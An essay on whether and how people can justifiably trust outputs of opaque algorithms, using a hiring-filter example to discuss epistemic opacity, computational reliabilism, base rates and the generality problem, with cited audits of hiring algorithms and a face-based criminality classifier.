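# Trusting algorithmic outputs without knowledge of their internals

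## What can be known about an opaque algorithm from outside

An algorithm is a procedure for turning an input into an output. People often act on the outputs of algorithms whose steps they do not know. Employers use algorithms to sort job applications, some American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and people who use search engines rely on them to choose what to read. An algorithm is opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to its output. That person may still have outside knowledge of the algorithm, which is knowledge of what goes in, what comes out and what happens when people use it. Philosophers and auditors have asked how much this knowledge helps someone make a good decision.

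In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, the philosopher Brett Karlan gives the example of Hallie, a hiring manager at a large technology company who has more than 250 applications for one entry-level job. She wants to hire someone good and to be fair to everyone who applied. A résumé filter that selects for signs of success in education and earlier jobs narrows the applicants to 15. She interviews six of them and hires one, who does well. Hallie does not know how the filter chose the 15, and she has not read the résumés it left out.

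### Opaque to whom, and why

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) defines epistemic opacity for scientific computing, and much of the later literature starts from this definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given moment if it has an epistemically relevant element that the person does not know at that moment. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and partly on the person. One mathematician may count a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to write down. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) interprets the relevant elements as the steps of a justification, which a person would have to check to be entitled to the result.

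The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. Hallie's filter can be opaque to her but transparent to the engineer who wrote it, and it can stop being opaque to her if she takes a course. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that writers on AI use "opacity" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people dealing with it. The definition above follows the second use. It also applies to human minds. Crooked Timber (2026) connects it with the old observation that people can track the inputs and outputs of many of their own mental processes without access to what happens in between.

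Humphreys added a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to X if X, given the kind of being X is, could not know all the relevant elements. He thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque to humans because they are too fast and too complex. Durán and Formanek distinguish lacking access to the steps from having every step and still being unable to survey them. If someone handed Hallie a complete log of the filter's arithmetic, she would have access, but she might not live long enough to check it. The main obstacles to understanding are size and tangled interactions, and speed matters less than Humphreys supposed. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, observes that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs.

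An algorithm can be opaque because it is complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or because its user lacks technical training, according to a division by Jenna Burrell that Doboszewski and Elder (2026) cite in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. A company can end secrecy by publishing, and a user can study or hire someone with the training, but neither does much for a neural network whose own builders cannot say why it rejected a given applicant. By contrast, the documentation for COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, suggests that it is simple enough to follow, and it is a black box only because its owner keeps it proprietary. Hallie may face all three obstacles at once. The firm that sold her the filter may also face some of them, since screening products often combine components from several vendors, which makes the source of a bias hard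 to isolate, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026).

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of training and identifies three things that a skilled person may still fail to see. The first is the algorithm itself, the high-level rule that turns applications into a shortlist. The second is its realisation in code, since many different programs can carry out the same rule. The third is the particular run of this program on this machine with these 250 files. A person can know any one of them without the others. Cosmologists, for example, knew what two standard software packages were meant to compute, but found coding errors that their field had missed. They found them by running the same model through both packages and comparing the results, which can be done from outside.

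Her example of a fault in a particular run bears even more directly on Hallie. Programs that score defendants for risk often use the number of prior arrests, and where police arrest one racial group more readily than another for the same conduct, the scores reflect that bias. To find it, a person has to know how the data were collected, because the algorithm and the code don't show it. By asking where the records came from, a person without the code could therefore learn something that a person with the full source code may miss.

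### Inputs, outputs and effects

Karlan calls knowledge of an algorithm's antecedents and effects "second-order knowledge", and notes that people can discuss the inputs, outputs and effects of systems whose inner workings they have never seen. Some of these three are much easier to find out about than others.

Inputs include both the information the filter takes in about each applicant and the past records its makers used to build it. Those records can reveal a lot about what a score means. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, introduced a recommender in 2023 that compares the text of a job posting with the text of a CV and predicts how well they match. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, report that the company trained it on the positive and negative replies of candidates whom its recruiters had contacted. A high score is therefore evidence that a person would welcome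 being contacted about the job, and only indirectly evidence that she would be good at it.

A list of an algorithm's input fields can mislead, because the text of a résumé can reveal an applicant's sex even when no field records it. An internal recruiting tool at Amazon learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026).

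Hallie has the 15 shortlisted names, but the filter's output also includes everyone it rejected. Totals can also hide important patterns. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the hiring service of Barcelona Activa, a city agency whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, however, 7.4% of women reached the shortlist, compared with 9.5% of men. Staff chose the search terms and picked from the platform's results, so these figures cannot show how much of the gap came from the software. The audit also had no data on candidates' qualifications.

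The lists produced by Jobindex's recommender are on record. On average, a woman with a CV online had 0.64 times a man's chance of appearing among the 100 candidates recommended for a job. However, Kaya and Bogers compared the lists with all the CVs online at the time, regardless of occupation, so the ratio reflects both any unfairness in the recommender and the tendency of men and women to work in different occupations.

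A tester can also run the filter on applications that nobody sent. The tester can take one résumé, change a single feature while keeping everything relevant to the job the same, and see whether the score changes. Hallie's records will seldom contain two applications that differ in only one feature, because her real applicants differ from one another in dozens of ways.

Effects are the hardest to know. They include who gets the job and how that person does in it, and even large organisations often lack this information. Jobindex does not learn whether employers hire the people its recruiters contact, and Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect what happens after it hands over a shortlist. Following candidates further can be informative. *Better Together* (2025) found that finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI-run interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage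 points more often than finalists chosen from résumés, though passing an interview does not show how someone will do in the job. Even if Hallie tracks her new employee's performance, she will not find out how the people she never interviewed would have done, and the same limit applies to every ordinary use of a filter.

The filter may also change Hallie's own choices. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés, some with advice from simulated AI models that favoured one racial group. People who worked without AI, or with a neutral model, chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates, while those with a moderately biased model followed its bias. At Jobindex, using the recommender seems to have narrowed the gap between men and women. Recruiters who looked at its list before doing their own search contacted women from that search at 0.88 times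 the rate for men, compared with 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the list. But recruiters chose when to consult the list, often according to how hard the job looked, so the list may not have caused the difference.

### This filter and others of its kind

Most of what an ordinary person knows about algorithms concerns general types rather than particular algorithms. Hallie may have read that résumé filters tend to reproduce the biases of past hiring. Karlan thinks this makes it very likely that she has failed her own standard of fairness. But he grants that general facts leave it hard to tell whether the particular filter in her case uses information in a problematic way.

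A general finding about a type of algorithm can be a poor guide to a particular one. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models used as screeners rate résumés they wrote themselves above résumés written by people, with a measured bias of 67% to 82% across major models. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models individually on cover letters from eleven, with the applicant's CV alongside. On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters 0.22 points more than its average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its own essentially nothing extra. The studies do not contradict each other, since one measured résumés and the other cover letters, but someone who knew only the first result would have expected Claude Haiku 4.5 to favour its own writing.

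Even knowing which model is used may not be enough. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the screener most affected by which model had written the letter when it was given the letter alone, and the least affected when it was also given the CV. Hallie would need to know how the model behaves as her company has set it up. That knowledge could also go out of date. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, for reasons that Galdón-Clavell could not determine.

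Getting particular knowledge mostly takes access and labour, and a tester has more of both than a user. Barcelona Activa used TalentClue for years without seeing its matching logic or the results of any fairness tests the vendor had run, and it had no record of which profiles each search had left out. The auditor never saw the matching logic either, but she had about 497,000 records covering five years and the time to break them down. Pagan and colleagues did not see inside any of their nine screeners, but they got what they wanted by generating 5,500 letters and collecting 414,000 scores. Hallie has only one pile of applications and one run. She could read the rejected résumés, but that would take the time the filter was supposed to save.

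Testers also face obstacles, some created with good intentions. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. Kaya and Bogers therefore had to infer gender from first names to find out whether women were at a disadvantage.

### Correct, one's own, and in line with one's values

Hallie might want to know whether the shortlist is correct, meaning that these 15 are among the strongest applicants. She might also want to know whether the decision she makes with it is her own, meaning that it accords with the ideals she sincerely accepts on reflection, or whether the filter favours what she values. People can easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

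Computational reliabilism, the view that an algorithm's reliability can justify belief in its output even if nobody can follow its workings, addresses only whether a shortlist is correct. The screeners that Pagan and colleagues tested were good at telling stronger candidates from weaker ones, at least when "stronger" meant having a CV whose text was close to the job description. Each screener agreed with the researchers' own classification on 86% to 94% of candidates. Yet in the worst pairing of writing tool and screener, about two in every 25 strong candidates lost their places because of which model had written their letters. A manager using that screener would have a mostly accurate shortlist that depended partly on something she doesn't care about. If she values fairness, her decision also falls short of her ideals, however well the new employee does.

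Now suppose Hallie makes the decision herself. She learns that the filter favours graduates of famous universities, so she goes back to the pile and adds people it passed over. She has acted on her ideals, even though the filter still favours something she does not. Something similar may happen at Jobindex. On the jobs where recruiters consulted the list, women were 71% as likely as men to be among its top candidates, and 79% as likely to hear from a recruiter who had picked them from it. None of this guarantees that the people Hallie added or kept are the best for the job.

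Even if the filter weighs exactly what Hallie would weigh, it can still choose the wrong people if the résumés are out of date or untrue. Using it would also go against her beliefs if she thinks a human being ought to read every application, because that belief is about how she chooses rather than whom she chooses.

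## Reliability as a reason to believe an output

Even if the 15 people on Hallie's shortlist are among the strongest applicants, she may have no good reason to believe that they are. Epistemologists call such a reason justification. In 1979 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism, the theory that justification depends on how a belief came about. In Frise's (2018) simplified version, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable belief-forming process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Perception justifies the beliefs it produces because it is usually accurate, whereas a lucky guess is true but unjustified because guessing is unreliable. A person's perceptual beliefs can be justified even if she doesn't know how her eyes work and has never asked herself whether they work well. Philosophers call theories like this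 externalist, because facts that the believer may be unaware of can justify her belief.

### From eyesight to algorithms

Durán and Formanek developed computational reliabilism by applying Goldman's idea to computer simulations. They hold that a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. They named four sources of reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma (2021) explain in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that verification compares a program's answers with known solutions, while validation compares them with experimental data. Robustness analysis helps researchers tell whether a result reflects the core of a model or is an artefact of one of its simplifications. Durán and Jongsma extended the view to medical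 AI, arguing that hospital staff can justifiably believe the chemotherapy dose an opaque program recommends if the program is reliable.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) is the fullest statement so far of the view that reliability justifies believing an output. It covers machine learning in general and sets out two rival definitions of justification. Under the first, which Durán associates with transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path. Under the second, which is Durán's own, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system gives true outputs most of the time, which requires its makers to have specified, coded, implemented and maintained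 it in line with a range of "reliability indicators".

The 2018 formula made reliability sufficient for justification. The newer definition also makes it necessary, which has an odd result if taken literally. Suppose Hallie checked every step of one run of a badly written filter and found no mistake. She would still lack justification for believing the output, because the filter is unreliable in general. Durán calls the definition provisional, and he could perhaps avoid this result by counting her checking as part of the system.

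He defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, though choosing that range is a separate problem. A filter could therefore be reliable before anyone has used it, and a run of lucky successes would not make it reliable.

Durán sorts the indicators into three types. One is technical performance, which includes error rates, benchmarks and validation. For instance, researchers can validate a program that forecasts the course of a disease by comparing its forecasts with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Poor technical practice counts against a system's reliability. The makers of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, tested its software too little and built in no backup for when it failed.

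The next type, computer-based scientific practice, covers how well the makers have built accepted concepts and theories into the algorithm. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, a system researchers used to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. It searches a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, so its suggestions draw on existing biology. The last type, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, covers debate, replication and other scrutiny after the outputs appear. When the baricitinib result came out, other scientists warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and work on the drug continued.

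### A classifier that scored well

Durán's main test case is a program meant to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) used ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom they classed as criminals, to train four classifiers. The best, a convolutional neural network (a kind of program widely used on images), had an AUC of 0.954. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality", according to which the faces of law-abiding people resemble one another more than criminals' faces do.

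The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen criminal's photo a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal's. It measures how well the scores rank people, and turning scores into labels also requires a cut-off. If every criminal scored between 0.40 and 0.45 and every other man scored below 0.30, the AUC would be 1, the highest possible value, but a cut-off of 0.5 would label every criminal a non-criminal. Durán mistakenly takes the AUC to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly. Wu and Zhang reported an accuracy of 89.51%, according to a passage quoted in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020). Labelling every man in the collection a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time.

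Even an accuracy of 89.51% gives little reason to believe that a particular man the network flags is a criminal. Wu and Zhang made this point themselves when their results alarmed journalists. Their network flagged 89% of the criminals and 7% of the non-criminals, and they put the rate of criminality in China at 0.36%. In a population of 100,000 men, 360 would then be criminals, and the network would flag about 320 of them. It would also flag about 6,975 of the other 99,640. Only 320 of the 7,295 flagged men, or 4.39%, would be criminals. A person who believed every flag would be wrong more than 95% of the time, so on Goldman's theory those beliefs would be unjustified even if the network performed as well on the public as it did on the photos.

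There is also reason to doubt that it would. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out overfitting, which is when a program learns accidents of its training examples, by giving the photos random labels and retraining the classifiers. Accuracy fell to about 48%, no better than chance, and they concluded that the original result was not due to overfitting. But the classifiers may have learned to recognise where the photos came from. The photos of criminals came from the police and the photos of non-criminals came from the web, so any consistent difference between the two sources would match the original labels perfectly. The test could not rule this out, because the random labels were unrelated to the source, and a network that had learned to recognise the source would also have dropped to chance.

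Bowyer and colleagues think this is what such programs learn. To show how easily it happens, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish police mugshots from a standard collection of face photos, and it did so accurately without using anything distinctive about individual faces. Wu and Zhang replied to their critics that they had cropped the photos to the face and tried to limit the effects of differences in cameras and image compression. They conceded that they could not control for the men's socioeconomic status, and guessed that the network would do worse if they could.

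### Why Durán rejects the score

Durán argues that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing someone is a criminal based on his face, however accurate their network is. He compares the network with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. He adds that researchers can manufacture accuracy by choosing their data and tuning the program's settings. His main complaint is that the work is "just a bunch of data analysis", using categories that have no connection with criminology, psychology or law.

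The comparison with Ptolemy is a good argument against the "law of normality" but a weaker one against the classifier's outputs. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables to predict where Mars would appear could be justified in believing the prediction even though the theory behind it was false. Reliabilism ought to allow this sort of case. The point about manufactured accuracy is stronger, but both it and the problem with the photo sources are reasons to doubt that the score measures reliability. Goldman could reject the classifier on both grounds without mentioning criminology.

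Durán wants to make a stronger claim, but his definition does not seem to support it. Suppose someone removed every difference between the photo sources, tested the network on the general public and found that its labels were nearly always right. If the indicators are only evidence of reliability, the network would be reliable without the missing ones, and belief in its outputs would be justified. If an algorithm cannot count as reliable without them, then justified belief requires more than a tendency towards truth, and his view departs somewhat from Goldman's.

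He might answer that the imagined case is impossible because criminality isn't the kind of thing a face could show. Bowyer and colleagues argue for this with photos of one man taken before he thinks of a crime, after he decides on it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. No one can sensibly say when his face becomes a criminal's. This is a good reason to expect the network to fail, but it comes from knowledge about crime and faces, and using it doesn't require looking inside the network.

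### The argument and its premises

With the problems of this one classifier set aside, the general argument for believing an opaque algorithm because it is reliable has four premises:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.
2. When Hallie believes that the shortlist is right, the filter is the process that produced her belief.
3. The filter is right often enough to count as reliable.
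4. People can establish that it is reliable without following its steps.

If the first three are true, Hallie is justified in believing that the 15 are among the strongest applicants. If the fourth is also true, somebody can find out that she is justified. Philosophers have argued against all four.

### The clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to externalism, from 1980, targets the idea that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He imagined a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his power leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City, but he has no other evidence about where the President is. Reliabilism seems to imply that Norman's belief is justified. BonJour thought it irrational, because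 as far as Norman can tell it is only a hunch.

Goldman replied that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed some sign of it. Since he hasn't, he ought to distrust the belief. This reply correctly implies that Norman's belief is unjustified, but it makes justification depend partly on what the believer has reason to think about the process.

Suppose Hallie finds an unlabelled program on an old office computer. It happens to be excellent at picking applicants, and she believes its first shortlist without asking what the program is. She is in Norman's position. On Durán's 2026 definition, her belief is justified, provided the program's makers did their work properly, because the definition does not require her to know anything about that work. The 2018 version was stricter because, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment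 of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Durán and Formanek also required people to give explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. Schmidt and Blatt call this version a hybrid, since it relies on both the facts about the process and the reasons the person can give.

The hybrid view handles Norman's case, but it makes justification harder for ordinary users to get. Hallie bought her filter from a vendor, and if she knows nothing about how well it performs, she is not much better placed than she was with the unlabelled program. Still, the Norman objection does not support the view that she must know how the filter works. Norman would be in a much better position if he had recorded 200 of his hunches and found that 195 were true, even though he would still have no idea how he did it.

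### The person and the machine

Schmidt and Blatt's own objection is to the assumption that the algorithm alone produces the belief. A person has to interpret the result first, and people do this differently. They describe a rescue robot whose display labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also makes a radiation map, which is designed for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could misread the map in a contaminated laboratory. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another.

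This seems right, and it applies to Hallie even if her filter works well. Suppose nearly everyone it picks is strong, but it also passes over 30 applicants who are just as good. She will usually be right if she believes the people on the list are strong, but if she also believes the people off the list are weaker, which the filter's output doesn't imply, she will be wrong about 30 of them.

Durán partly accepts the point in a footnote to *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025), where he says that the process includes not just the algorithm but also the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Schmidt and Blatt reply that he does not work out the consequences. One is that no vendor can truthfully advertise a filter as a source of justified belief for everyone who buys it.

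### How reliable is reliable enough

Schmidt and Blatt also complain that computational reliabilism sets no threshold. At a minimum, a process should produce more true beliefs than false ones, but many purposes require a much higher proportion of true beliefs. A useless process can also have a high overall accuracy rate. If 15 of Hallie's 250 applicants are strong, a filter that labelled all 250 "not strong" would be right 94% of the time. Hallie would need to know how often the filter misses strong applicants, how often it passes weak ones, and whether these rates differ between groups.

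Schmidt and Blatt argue that the higher the moral stakes, the more reliable an algorithm must be before we are justified in believing its output. They support this with a well-known pair of cases. You drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that the bank opens then. If missing the deposit would mean a small fine, you seem to know that the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, you seem not to know until you have checked, although your memory is just as good. Philosophers call this influence of practical stakes on knowledge pragmatic encroachment. On this view, a radiation map must be right far more often than a film recommender before belief in its output is justified. Schmidt and Blatt think that a person should also give more thorough reasons for relying on the map.

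Many philosophers reject encroachment and would say that your belief about the bank is equally justified in both cases, and that the stakes affect only what you should do. Suppose acting on an output gains *G* if the output is right and loses *L* if it is wrong, compared with not acting. If the output is right with probability *p*, acting is worthwhile on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). So *p* must exceed 50% when the loss equals the gain, and 99% when the loss is 99 times the gain. Whichever side is right about encroachment, someone deciding whether to use an algorithm will need a higher success rate when more is at stake, so the dispute may not matter much in practice.

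Humphreys has raised a related problem about serious errors that are too rare to affect the success rate. If a face-matching program with an excellent record places one innocent person at the scene of a crime, he thinks people may have to stop calling it reliable. Durán replies that the program still counts as reliable if the error was random. To check, people can run the program again under similar conditions, and if the same error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test is less useful for an algorithm that always gives the same output for the same input. Hallie's filter might misread one unusual résumé every time and do well on all the others, and rerunning it would not show whether the fault was isolated or widespread.

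Durán proposes several remedies for systematic errors. When conditions change, as when people began wearing masks in front of face-recognition systems, users should suspend their judgement that the system is reliable until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. When an indicator is the wrong one, as he thinks accuracy was for the face classifier, they should replace it with a better one. Sometimes an indicator is missing. NarxCare, a program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. In such cases Durán relies on people to check and debate important outputs. He admits that this is a partial return to a human-centred epistemology.

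### Whether understanding comes back

That admission bears on the premise that people can establish reliability without following an algorithm's steps. Validation fits the premise well, since a tester needs only the outputs and the right answers. The indicators concerned with scientific practice fit it less well. For example, to know that BenevolentAI draws on accepted relations between genes and drugs, someone has to know roughly how it gets from its data to a suggestion. This requires much less than following every calculation, but more than knowing inputs, outputs and effects. A buyer who has only this outside knowledge of a filter would have to rely on someone else to confirm that it meets such indicators.

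Durán considers a version of BenevolentAI that has no biology built in and finds drugs by data analysis alone. He thinks researchers could still be justified in believing its suggestions after comparing them with what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. The published chapter adds that this moves the reliability from the algorithm to the person who interprets its outputs, a remark that does not appear in the preprint, *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025). If so, the algorithm has supplied a good guess and the trials justify believing it.

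Debate about an algorithm's outputs mostly requires understanding of the world. One model for predicting the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. According to Durán, the finding was statistically accurate, but doctors tend to assume that such a model compares patients who receive the same care, and this one did not. A doctor who knows how her hospital treats people with asthma can spot the problem from the outputs. So the second and third types of indicator do require understanding, but much of it is understanding of medicine or crime, which people can have even when the algorithm is opaque. The only knowledge they require of the algorithm's internals is a general knowledge of its design.

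Ramón Alvarado, another philosopher of computing, thinks that computational reliabilism still requires knowledge of an algorithm's internals. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises three problems for it. One is how the things that are supposed to make an algorithm reliable give warrant to its results. Good programmers with good procedures sometimes write bad filters, so reliabilists need to explain how the quality of the programmers and procedures supports belief in a filter's output. Durán answers with the example of a microscope, whose users rely on the laws of optics, their own skill and a community that can judge their observations. He says there is nothing "spooky" about reliability coming from such sources, but he declines to explain how it does. The comparison may not carry over to machine learning. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial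 intelligence*, argues that the principles entitling scientists to rely on deep learning are philosophically new.

Alvarado next objects that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. A filter's reliability surely does depend on its internal features, since a filter with different code might pick different people. But it doesn't follow that a person must know those features to know that the filter is reliable, just as she needn't know what is inside a thermometer to know that it is reliable if it has always agreed with others. Durán and Jongsma concede more than they need to when they add transparency to the list of indicators and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. If they mean this strictly, nobody could establish reliability from outside knowledge alone, and the view would lose its main attraction.

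The remaining challenge is opacity about errors. Hallie can learn from a success rate how often to expect mistakes, but little about which mistakes they will be or where they come from. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the view still requires some transparency. They want developers to give independent certifiers a "construction model", which would list a system's main parts, the important design choices and the problems its makers foresee. This seems a reasonable requirement, since a certifier could use the list to decide what to test and Hallie would never have to read it.

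### Believing an output and acting on it

Even if all four premises hold and Hallie is justified in believing the filter's output, she may still be wrong to act on it. A filter might correctly predict that applicants who care for a sick relative will work fewer late evenings. Her belief about those applicants would be justified, but turning them away because of it could still be unfair. Smart and co-authors argue more generally in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that in high-stakes areas, reliability does not supply the moral justification that using a system requires. They think most people who use machine learning are already reliabilists without knowing it, and they want human procedures to surround the machine's outputs as a moral "wrapper".

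Durán agrees with his critics on this point. He and Jongsma hold that reliable results are necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to be justified in acting. They imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can believe the output and still disagree about which risk is worse, and a more accurate algorithm would not settle that disagreement.

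It is less clear that justified belief is always necessary. Imagine a screening test for a serious disease with the same error rates as the face classifier, in a population where 0.36% of people have the disease. A doctor should not believe that a patient who tests positive has the disease, since the chance is only 4.39%. But that is about 12 times the chance before the test, and if a safe and cheap scan could show whether the patient has the disease, she should probably order it.

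## What test results and direct checks show about a single output

People can become confident in a single output of an opaque algorithm by consulting the algorithm's test record or by checking the output directly. After a positive screening test, for example, a doctor can look up how often the test is right about patients like hers, or order a scan to check this patient's result. A test record is evidence about the algorithm, so someone still has to work out what it implies for a particular case. A direct check provides evidence about the case itself, and it can succeed even if the algorithm has a poor record or none at all.

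### How much a clean record supports

Suppose the vendor of Hallie's filter tried it on 300 résumés that experts had already graded, and it made no errors. Its true error rate could still be above zero. A filter that gets one résumé in 100 wrong has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of grading all 300 correctly, and a worse filter is less likely to do so. The test therefore gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. After *n* tests without an error, the upper bound is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 tests without an error. A single error among the original 300 would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

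Now suppose that 20 of the 300 résumés came from people changing careers. If the filter made no errors on those 20, that only puts its error rate for career changers below about 14%. If one applicant in 15 is a career changer, and the filter misjudges 14% of them and nobody else, its overall error rate is 0.93%, and the vendor could truthfully advertise a rate below 1%.

The arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and that the vendor drew them at random from cases like Hallie's. Three hundred copies of one résumé under different names would be a good test of how the filter treats names, but of little use for estimating its error rate on real applicants.

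### Alarms and base rates

Even precise error rates aren't enough to determine how far to believe a particular output, as the face classifier showed. Suppose Hallie buys a program that detects invented qualifications. It flags 90% of the résumés that contain an invention (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of those that don't (its specificity). If 1 résumé in 100 contains an invention, then out of 10,000 the program flags 90 dishonest ones and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of the résumés it flags contain an invention. That share rises quickly as inventions become more common.

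| Résumés with an invention | Alarms that are right | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 20 in 100 | 82% | 2.6% |
| 50 in 100 | 95% | 9.5% |

Odds give the same figures for alarms more quickly. The program is 18 times as likely to flag a dishonest résumé as an honest one (90% against 5%), so an alarm multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4.

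A vendor that tests the program on résumés of which half are dishonest will find that 95% of the program's alarms are right, while Hallie, using the same program, may find that 15% are. To predict her figure, she would need to know what share of her applicants lie, which she wouldn't learn from reading the program's code.

### Which cases count

A success rate applies to a class of cases, and a single case belongs to many classes. Suppose one of Hallie's applicants is a nurse who retrained as a programmer. The filter might be right about 95% of all applicants, 98% of programmers and 75% of career changers. It is not obvious which of these figures measures the reliability of the process that produced its verdict on her. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is one of the best-known objections to process reliabilism, and it carries over to computational reliabilism.

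The philosopher James Beebe suggested a statistical rule: keep dividing a class by any factor that changes the success rate, until no further factor makes a difference. The nurse would then count as a career changer rather than just an applicant, and probably as something narrower still. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, proved that this rule either gives no definite answer or makes reliability trivial. A sufficiently narrow class contains only correct outputs or only incorrect ones, so every correct output would come from a perfectly reliable process. Hallie would then have to know whether the verdict on the nurse was right before she could say whether the process behind it was reliable.

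A method can have a perfect record on a narrow class of cases without being reliable. For example, a person who "multiplies" numbers by adding them is always right when both numbers are 2, but wrong for every other pair of positive whole numbers.

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that measuring over the widest possible class of inputs is no better. An image-recognition program takes in a grid of numbers, and many possible grids look like television static. The program will usually label them anyway. Almost every machine-learning system is therefore unreliable when measured over every possible input, yet people can surely get justified beliefs from some of them.

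Buijsman proposes measuring reliability over cases that resemble the actual one in both output and input. If a program reports a hammer in a photo, the relevant cases are those in which it reports a hammer and those in which it should have. The restriction to similar outputs matters because image programs that are good at recognising teapots and hammers can be bad at recognising screens and printers. From these cases, he keeps the ones whose inputs differ from the actual photo only in small and plausible ways. He also requires that the program's success in these cases not be accidental, and he thinks training on similar examples usually ensures this.

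The proposal gives sensible results for a program that guesses people's gender from their faces. Buijsman cites a study in which the program's accuracy was around 99% for white men and 65.3% for the group it did worst on. On his view, a user could be justified in believing the program's answer about a white man but not its answer about a woman from that group, even if the user did exactly the same thing both times.

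He does not say exactly how similar the cases must be. The range should be wide enough to exclude the person who multiplies by adding, but not so wide that it includes conditions nothing like the actual ones. Narrowing the range also leaves fewer test cases, and Hallie will seldom have many that closely resemble the nurse's. The vendor had 300 résumés, of which 20 were from career changers and perhaps two of those from former nurses. Two tests without an error put the error rate below 78%, which is almost no information.

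### Whether a new case is similar

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases an algorithm was tested on and the cases it is now used on. Buijsman describes an experiment with an image program that recognised vehicles in their usual positions with complete confidence. When the experimenters rotated the vehicles, the program labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute, an overturned school bus as a snowplough and an overturned fire engine as a bobsleigh. It misclassified 97% of the possible poses, often with high confidence. More tests on vehicles in their usual positions would not have revealed these errors.

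The world can also change while the algorithm stays the same. Programs that forecast product demand worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors had learned to flag sudden purchases of garden equipment, but many honest customers made such purchases during the pandemic. Hallie could face a similar change if the vendor tested her filter on applications that people wrote themselves, but most of her applicants now use a language model. Even a change in how many applicants lie would alter what an alarm means, as the table shows, although the detector would be just as good at telling honest résumés from dishonest ones.

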